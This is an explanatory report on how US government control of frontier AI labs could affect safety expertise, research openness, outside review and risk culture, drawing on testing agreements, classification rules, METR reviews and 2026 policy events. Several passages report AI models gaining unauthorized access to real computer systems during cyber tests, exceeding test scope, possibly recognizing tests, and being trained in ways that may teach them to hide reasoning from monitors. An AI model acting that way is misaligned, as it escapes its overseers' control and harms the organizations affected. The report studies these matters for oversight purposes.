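# Keeping safety expertise and practice intact when frontier AI moves into government hands

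## What it means for an AI lab to move into government hands

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each of these labs has a safety team that works to find, measure and reduce the dangers of the lab's own models. The labs publish some of that work and let some outsiders test their models. These arrangements developed in private firms, and a government that took over a lab, or only some of its decisions, could keep, change or end them.

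*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes nationalization as a continuum with outright seizure at the far end. Well short of seizure, a government can gain a say over who holds a model, who has access to it and who may release it. For safety work, the useful questions are who hires the staff, who decides what they may publish, and who can stop a project.

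### Forms of state control

| Form | Who hires staff | Who decides on publication | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | The company | The company, except for the state's own test results | The company |
| Contract | The company, though the state must clear anyone who does secret work | The company for its own research, the agency for secret work it pays for | Either side can end the contracted work |
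| Condition on release | The company | The company for papers, the state for models | The state can block a release; the company decides on the rest |
| Equity stake | The company's managers | The company's managers | The board, on which the state has whatever votes its shares carry |
| Defense Production Act order | The company | The company | The company, though the state can put its own orders first |
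| Government-owned, contractor-run laboratory | The contractor, subject to clearance | The agency | The agency, or Congress through the budget |
| Outright ownership | The state | The state | The state |

Under a testing agreement, a company lets government staff examine a model, usually before release. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's founding statute lets it set standards but not enforce them (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*), so a bad test result is only advisory. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds classified tests of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The agency shares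 its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn everything the tests revealed about its own model.

A contract makes the government a customer. The company can refuse terms it dislikes, as Anthropic did in early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but refusing gets harder as the government accounts for more of its business. Contracts also bring secrecy into the company, because the state can classify work done on its behalf.

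Conditions on release go further, since they give the state a veto. Mark and Scher compare them with the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. They argue that a general scheme of this kind would need a new act of Congress, because courts now demand clear authorization before an agency regulates matters of major economic or political importance. Without such an act, the scheme might not survive in court, but a government in a hurry may not wait for one. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without any new statute.

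Equity stakes are hard to place in a ranking by strength. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds five percent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A stake of that size would give the state money and perhaps some say in company decisions, but much less power over any given model than a veto over its release. A large stake with board seats would give it more power.

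The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president compel companies directly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how a law for mobilizing industry in wartime became a general-purpose tool of economic intervention as the idea of national defense widened. Its powers are still specific. The president can issue "rated orders", which take precedence over a company's private contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials, and require companies to hand over information. The Biden administration used the act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety-test results, and nobody had challenged that order in court when the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Mark and Scher nonetheless think the act is a poor basis for safety rules, because Congress wrote it to increase supply. On their reading,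 it could not support a ban on releasing a model or the classification of AI research. It could still hurt safety work indirectly, since an order giving the military first call on a lab's computing power would delay the lab's other computing work, including safety experiments.

Partial nationalization means that the state controls some of a private lab's decisions without owning the lab. It covers everything between a testing agreement and the last two rows of the table.

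In a government-owned, contractor-run laboratory, the state owns the site, the equipment and usually the results, and pays an outside organization to run it. The US nuclear weapons laboratories work this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government from 1943 until 2006, and the scientists there were university employees. This arrangement lets the operator hire people without following civil service rules or pay scales. It can also give the government the control over publication that a private lab has over its own researchers' work. A safety researcher could keep the same employer, salary and desk but need an agency's permission for every paper.

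Under outright ownership, the government controls the lab directly. Public advocates include the journalist Spencer Ackerman (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, October 2026), and opponents include the R Street Institute (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a similar arrangement, a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under such a project and high under today's light regulation. They rate the risk that humans lose control of the AI itself as high under both. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and both researchers want a global halt to frontier development. Still, the ratings separate two dangers that arguments about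 nationalization often conflate. Good security can largely keep a model away from terrorists, but keeping the model itself under control depends on safety research and on people who act on it.

### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed in 2024 that a lab would move from one end of this scale to the other in steps, a process they called soft nationalization. They predict that the American government will gradually tighten its control over frontier labs, using one policy lever after another as national security seems to require. They list thirteen groups of levers. Some concern management and money, such as government oversight of daily operations or the purchase of shares. Others directly affect safety staff by restricting whom a lab may employ, where its people may work next, and which research it may circulate. Cheng and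 Katzke do not recommend any of these measures.

They expect full nationalization only as a last resort, mostly for practical reasons. American policymakers tend to trust private competition to produce new technology. Some frontier labs are part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other businesses depend on the models. A seizure would bring years of litigation and might end the country's technical lead.

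Critics of this forecast reply that such obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary technology. They argue that a government that came to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke concede that this could happen, but argue that a government can get the control it cares about, for instance over weapons and cyber operations, without the burden of owning a company. The disagreement depends on how alarmed officials become and how quickly, which nobody can determine by studying the law.

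The Cairo Review's essay describes a similar path in three stages. In the first, visibility, labs report on their models and submit them for testing. In the second, conditional permission, the government gets a say over risky releases. In the third, operational integration, labs run classified projects and depend on defense money. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if integration fails or a crisis strikes. American events since 2024 fit the early part of this path reasonably well, which gives the idea some support, though they would also fit a government that stops halfway.

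If government control grows gradually, the handover will have no single date. Publication rules might change one year and hiring rules another, while the lab remains a private company in name. It could lose much of what makes its safety work good before anyone calls it nationalized.

### How classification works

Classification legally restricts information to people whom the state has approved to see it. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic American rules. It defines three levels by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, which include the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Much AI safety research studies what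 a model can do and how its safeguards fail, so it fits these categories at least as well as research that makes models more powerful.

An official can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so most of a private lab's work falls outside the classification system. A paper that company staff write with company money is not normally eligible. The same paper could be eligible if they wrote it under a defense contract, as could nearly everything produced in a government-owned laboratory. Contractors who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it as though it were already classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

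The order places some limits on classification. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and when there is significant doubt, they should leave information unclassified. People with authorized access may challenge a classification without reprisal and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they have to know roughly what to ask for. If an official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, information stays classified for ten years by default, and for as long as 25. After ten years, an AI safety finding would be mainly of historical interest.

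A person needs three things to see classified information: a clearance, which is the state's approval after a background investigation; a signed nondisclosure agreement; and a "need to know", meaning that the person's own task requires the information. The need-to-know rule leads to compartmentalization, in which cleared people see only what their own work requires. Its strictest form is the special access program, which only a few top officials can create and which must keep its membership small. Even at the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the secrecy system, access to such a program may be limited to the director. So an AI expert with a Top Secret clearance might still not be allowed to see a particular model's test results.

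Under Executive Order 13526, information is open until an official classifies it, but some nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists until the government reviews and releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the wartime secrecy. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the act was the first American statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The secrecy applies even to private companies and university researchers who have never taken government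 money.

Mark and Scher found no standing authority to classify private AI research and concluded that Congress would have to create one. Such a law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which permits a ban on publishing only if the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That leaves government contracts and government ownership of the lab as the main ways AI safety research could become secret.

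### What a lab could lose

Suppose an AI lab has a safety team of eighty, publishes its methods, has an outside institute test its models, and has engineers who halt a training run when a result looks wrong. If a government agency takes it over, the lab can lose any one of these four things while keeping the others.

**Expertise** is the knowledge and skill of the people who do safety work, much of which nobody has written down. Suppose that thirty of the eighty people are foreign citizens who cannot get clearances, and they leave. The agency keeps publishing and the institute keeps testing. The replacements report every problem they see, but they miss the signs that a model is behaving well only because it has recognized that it is being tested.

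**Research openness** is the freedom to share methods and results with researchers elsewhere. In this version, all eighty people stay, and the institute's testers get clearances and keep coming. But the team's new technique for catching a deceptive model is classified Secret, so researchers at a rival lab with the same problem never hear of it.

**External scrutiny** is the examination of a developer's safety claims by people who do not answer to the developer. Here the team stays and keeps publishing papers, but the agency ends the institute's access to the models. Only the project's own staff can then check whether the latest system passed the tests, although anyone can read how the tests work.

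**Risk culture** is an organization's shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on danger. It can weaken even when the staff, papers and testers all remain. Suppose a team facing a deadline sees a warning that used to halt a run, but continues the run, and nothing bad happens. By the fifth time, the engineers have stopped mentioning the warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed.

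There are three main views on how state control would affect these four things. The first is that it would help, because a government project can put safety ahead of sales and has the power to impose safeguards. The second is that it would do harm, because secrecy and top-down command would drive out the people and shut out the critics that good safety work depends on. The third is that the owner matters less than the project's internal rules, especially those on who may halt the work and who gets to see the evidence for halting it.

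## Safety practice at private labs today and how strong it is

A government that took over an AI lab would inherit its existing safety practice, some of which is weaker than the labs' descriptions suggest. Anthropic is the best-documented example. It publishes more than its competitors, outsiders have examined it closely, and independent graders rank it first, so its weaknesses are probably not the worst in the industry.

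### What a leading lab does

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model for signs of deception or knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Labs also run dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. Testers often switch off the safeguards and give the model tools, because a less thorough test could make a dangerous model look harmless. The lab then publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, dangers and safeguards.

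Safety frameworks are supposed to make sure that a company acts on bad test results. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. For example, a model that could substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon would need filters against requests for such help and better protection against theft.

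Risk reports are newer. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations the company expected to take on later. The report rates the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their dangers.

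A risk report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

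The company also has an unusual governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, a rule meant to leave that choice to people with no financial stake. The Trust may also request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

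### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, and they may not punish staff who warn of catastrophic dangers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

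The Californian law lets each company set its own thresholds and does not require outside testing. A company must keep its published promises, but it can rewrite them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses two examples that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic also wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

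Much of the safety practice at careful labs is voluntary. No American law requires a company to do interpretability research, give METR access to confidential material, publish a 186-page risk report or give board seats to a trust. Even California's legal requirements may not last, since Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

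The fullest public check on a lab's safety argument came in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method and kept all its conclusions.

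The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and a model that can't do catastrophic damage is fairly safe whether or not its training worked. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR could therefore accept the conclusion and still call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were also not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, so a finding of low risk is weak reassurance.

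Examples withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had found a similar gap between evidence and conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that covered whether its models could automate research. The section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" risk rating on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

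Assurances of safety that rest on models' limited capabilities weaken as the models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also become less sure, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its admission that its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities.

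Outsiders now see more than the October reviewers did. That month Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access* (2026). But it can still withhold evidence. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

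The sharpest critic of the arrangement is Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at the labs, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed these ties and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. The October review suggests that the ties do not stop METR from publishing unwelcome findings. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

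### The 2026 incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. All three happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, but the search missed some records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

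On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Also in August, METR published an investigation of an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

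The labs disclosed a good deal. Anthropic notified the affected parties, published its search methods and admitted that its first search had failed. It was less frank in its first letter to Congress, which attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. Misconfiguration and misaligned goals could both have contributed. The misconfiguration gave access to real systems, but it does not explain why a model used that access.

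The labs took longer to notice problems than to disclose them. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights another lapse disclosed in the August risk report, an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz lists further lapses from the same report. Agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and Anthropic's training put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide the reasoning that monitors look for.

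On the public evidence, most of these were failures to look for problems rather than normalization of deviance. At least two labs seem to have acted on the warnings once they had them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents, though no law required them to.

### Safety teams and their authority

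In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share.

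OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A team's work can continue after it closes if the company moves its members into other groups. But staff spread across product teams have no leader whose main job is to argue for safety, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the work continues.

Little information is available on how much computing power safety research gets today. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic uses massive amounts of computing power internally to speed up AI research, which Amodei regards as ordinary business. Neither gives a figure for safety work, so outsiders cannot tell whether its share is rising or falling.

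The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes no safety team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Anthropic that can stop a project against the wishes of the company's leaders. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent in other ways. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and it recommends that Anthropic restore the pause commitments it abandoned.

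### The latest grades

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies in July 2026. The five Western labs with the most prominent models received the following grades.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
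| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek also failed overall, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. Meta moved up from a D.

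These grades are expert opinions, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. They are a poor guide to the chance of an accident at any given lab. The panel considered no evidence from after June 3, so the grades don't reflect the summer's disclosures or METR's new access. Still, the differences between companies are too large to attribute only to reviewers' personal judgment. A government would take over a working safety organization if it absorbed Anthropic, but would have to build most of one if it absorbed xAI.

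The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is understandable for a company that fears losing its lead to a less careful rival, but it makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when it matters most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

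### What a takeover could break

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. Secrecy would therefore do the most damage to the area where their practice is strongest. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that publication is the main way competing labs learn about one another's safety methods, because private exchanges are socially and legally difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than lab employees from faster AI development, and it lets others check the evaluators' work.

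Access for outside reviewers is just as valuable and even easier to lose. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed. By reading the internal report, METR exposed doubts about monitoring that the public version concealed. Both discoveries depended on Anthropic's consent. Outside review is also spreading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A new owner could end such access without breaking any American law, and it is uncertain whether reviewers with security clearances could replace it.

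The skill of experienced safety staff and their willingness to report bad news are harder to measure. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, which suggests that a lab can quickly lose a safety team when its leaders and safety researchers disagree about priorities.

State control could do less harm where safety practice is already weak. Companies have withdrawn pledges to pause, safety teams never had the power to halt projects, and no lab has a reliable method of proving that a model is aligned, so a government takeover would not remove any of these protections. Openness is also limited under private ownership. In November, Anthropic redacted evidence that other researchers could have used, to protect its lead, and a government could do the same to protect the country's lead. But a company's redactions cover only its own confidential material, whereas classification could also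 cover the papers its researchers now publish freely, and people who shared them could go to prison.

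## How far American labs have already moved toward the state since 2024

The US government does not own or run any of the leading AI labs. Since 2024, though, the labs have given government testers early access to their models and sold special versions to the military. In June 2026, two of them restricted access to their best models because officials wanted them to.

### Testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements on August 29, 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. The office would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Neither company promised to follow the suggestions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide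 for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess their models' capabilities and help improve security before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their own agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan.

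More companies now take part, but the government's interest has narrowed. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as matching a model's behavior to human values, toward protection against threats like cyberattacks. Testers who mainly look for hacking skills can tell a lab little about whether its alignment training worked.

### The military and the weapons laboratories as customers

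In June and July 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop national security uses of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned far more elsewhere, so the money alone gave the department little leverage over them.

The labs also began building products only for government. In January 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own cloud systems. In June, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. These models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. Intelligence analysts need this, but it means public tests of Claude do not fully show how the agencies' version behaves.

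Work with the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, has been friendlier and probably more useful for safety. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from three of the laboratories to use. Anthropic worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics such as reactors or medicine. In preliminary tests, the filter sorted 96 percent of questions correctly. A private lab would struggle to build such a filter alone, because most people who know which details are dangerous hold clearances and cannot discuss them. In December 2025, the leading labs signed memoranda with the department to support the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI.

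### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to buy AI on terms that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions on military customers but wanted to keep two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons.

Pentagon officials argued that the law already constrains the military and that a supplier should have no veto over operations. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can infer from data the government can legally buy. Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and threatened otherwise either to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a "supply chain risk". The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that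 the same supplier is both indispensable and dangerous.

Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth chose the supply chain label, which Congress intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. The label does more damage than a cancelled contract because it also bars other Pentagon contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work.

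Anthropic sued, and two courts issued different preliminary rulings. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the designation, issued under another statute, while it considered the case. In August, the administration was still fighting for the designation in federal courts, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and severe critic of the administration.

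OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems within a day of the deadline. It named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. To enforce these limits, it said, the models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep control of their safeguards, and its own cleared staff would stay involved. After criticism, including petitions by lab employees, it added clearer wording on domestic surveillance.

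Interpretations differ on whether these protections are weaker than the ones Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes and ties several of its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which a later administration could change. OpenAI runs the system itself and argues that this protects more than a written ban would. It may be right, but outsiders cannot check because the deployment is classified.

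xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline, and Google signed a classified agreement in April. With several suppliers available, the Pentagon has less reason to accept any one lab's conditions. A lab's safety team can still persuade its leaders to refuse a use, but the lab then loses a customer and may not prevent the use.

### Executive Order 14409

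Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set out the government's first general procedure for frontier models. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company held back the model's public release and gave about 150 organizations early access so that they could repair their systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order turned a similar sequence into policy. The provisions that matter most to developers are in Section 3.

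Section 3(a) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The process does not measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons or its tendency to deceive its developers. A badly misaligned model with modest hacking skills could therefore fall outside the category.

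Before deciding which models qualify for designation, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it habitually works in secret, and companies have no stated way to appeal. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that a company can decline the program but not the label.

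**Access for up to 30 days.** Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the developer's secrets. It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before the partners' access, the public could wait longer than 30 days.

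An earlier draft had set a 90-day period, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because it would let labs comply without delaying releases. Avoiding delays is a reasonable aim for a cyber test, but the shorter period leaves little time for a slower investigation of why a model behaves as it does.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so the clause limits only Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws and gives companies no right to sue the government for violating the order.

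The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and adds no money for the new work. A developer could decline to take part, and a narrow threshold could leave out important models. The service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Companies that do participate may face closer questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

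Three days later, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also requires those systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. So the government was trying to slow the spread of the strongest models to outsiders while speeding up their adoption within its own agencies.

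### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the release of GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored access on July 1.

American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company cannot easily confirm the nationality of everyone who uses its chatbot. That may explain why a restriction on exports also cut off the American public's access to the models. The law behind the Commerce Department's controls exempts the department's export control decisions from much of the court review that other agencies face.

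The Center for American Progress calls the action a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. The action did contradict what most readers would have taken the disclaimer to promise, but not its wording, because the Commerce Department used a separate power that Section 5 had left untouched.

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

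Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI. The Center for American Progress infers pressure from the timing, since the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. The inference is plausible, and Altman's complaint makes it unlikely that the company would have chosen the delay unprompted. But OpenAI could also have had ordinary reasons to cooperate, including its Pentagon contract and a real concern about hackers.

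These episodes set a precedent that officials can stop a release a lab's leaders favor, which no safety team at a major lab can do. The public evidence does not show whether the government restored access because of better safeguards, new test results or negotiation, so safety teams cannot learn from the decision what would satisfy officials next time.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies at the White House on August 4. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. A company that wasn't at the meeting may have to prepare for a review without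 knowing its rules.

In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups praised the administration's wish to advance AI safely but objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to frontier systems.

The government can fairly keep the exact hacking tasks in a benchmark secret, because a public list would help attackers and developers could train their models to score low on it. Those reasons don't apply to its deadlines, the grounds for delaying a release or the way a company can object. Without this information, outside researchers cannot judge whether the process makes anyone safer, and the Center for American Progress worries that officials could use the process to reward friends and punish critics. The center gives hypothetical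 examples rather than evidence that this has happened.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

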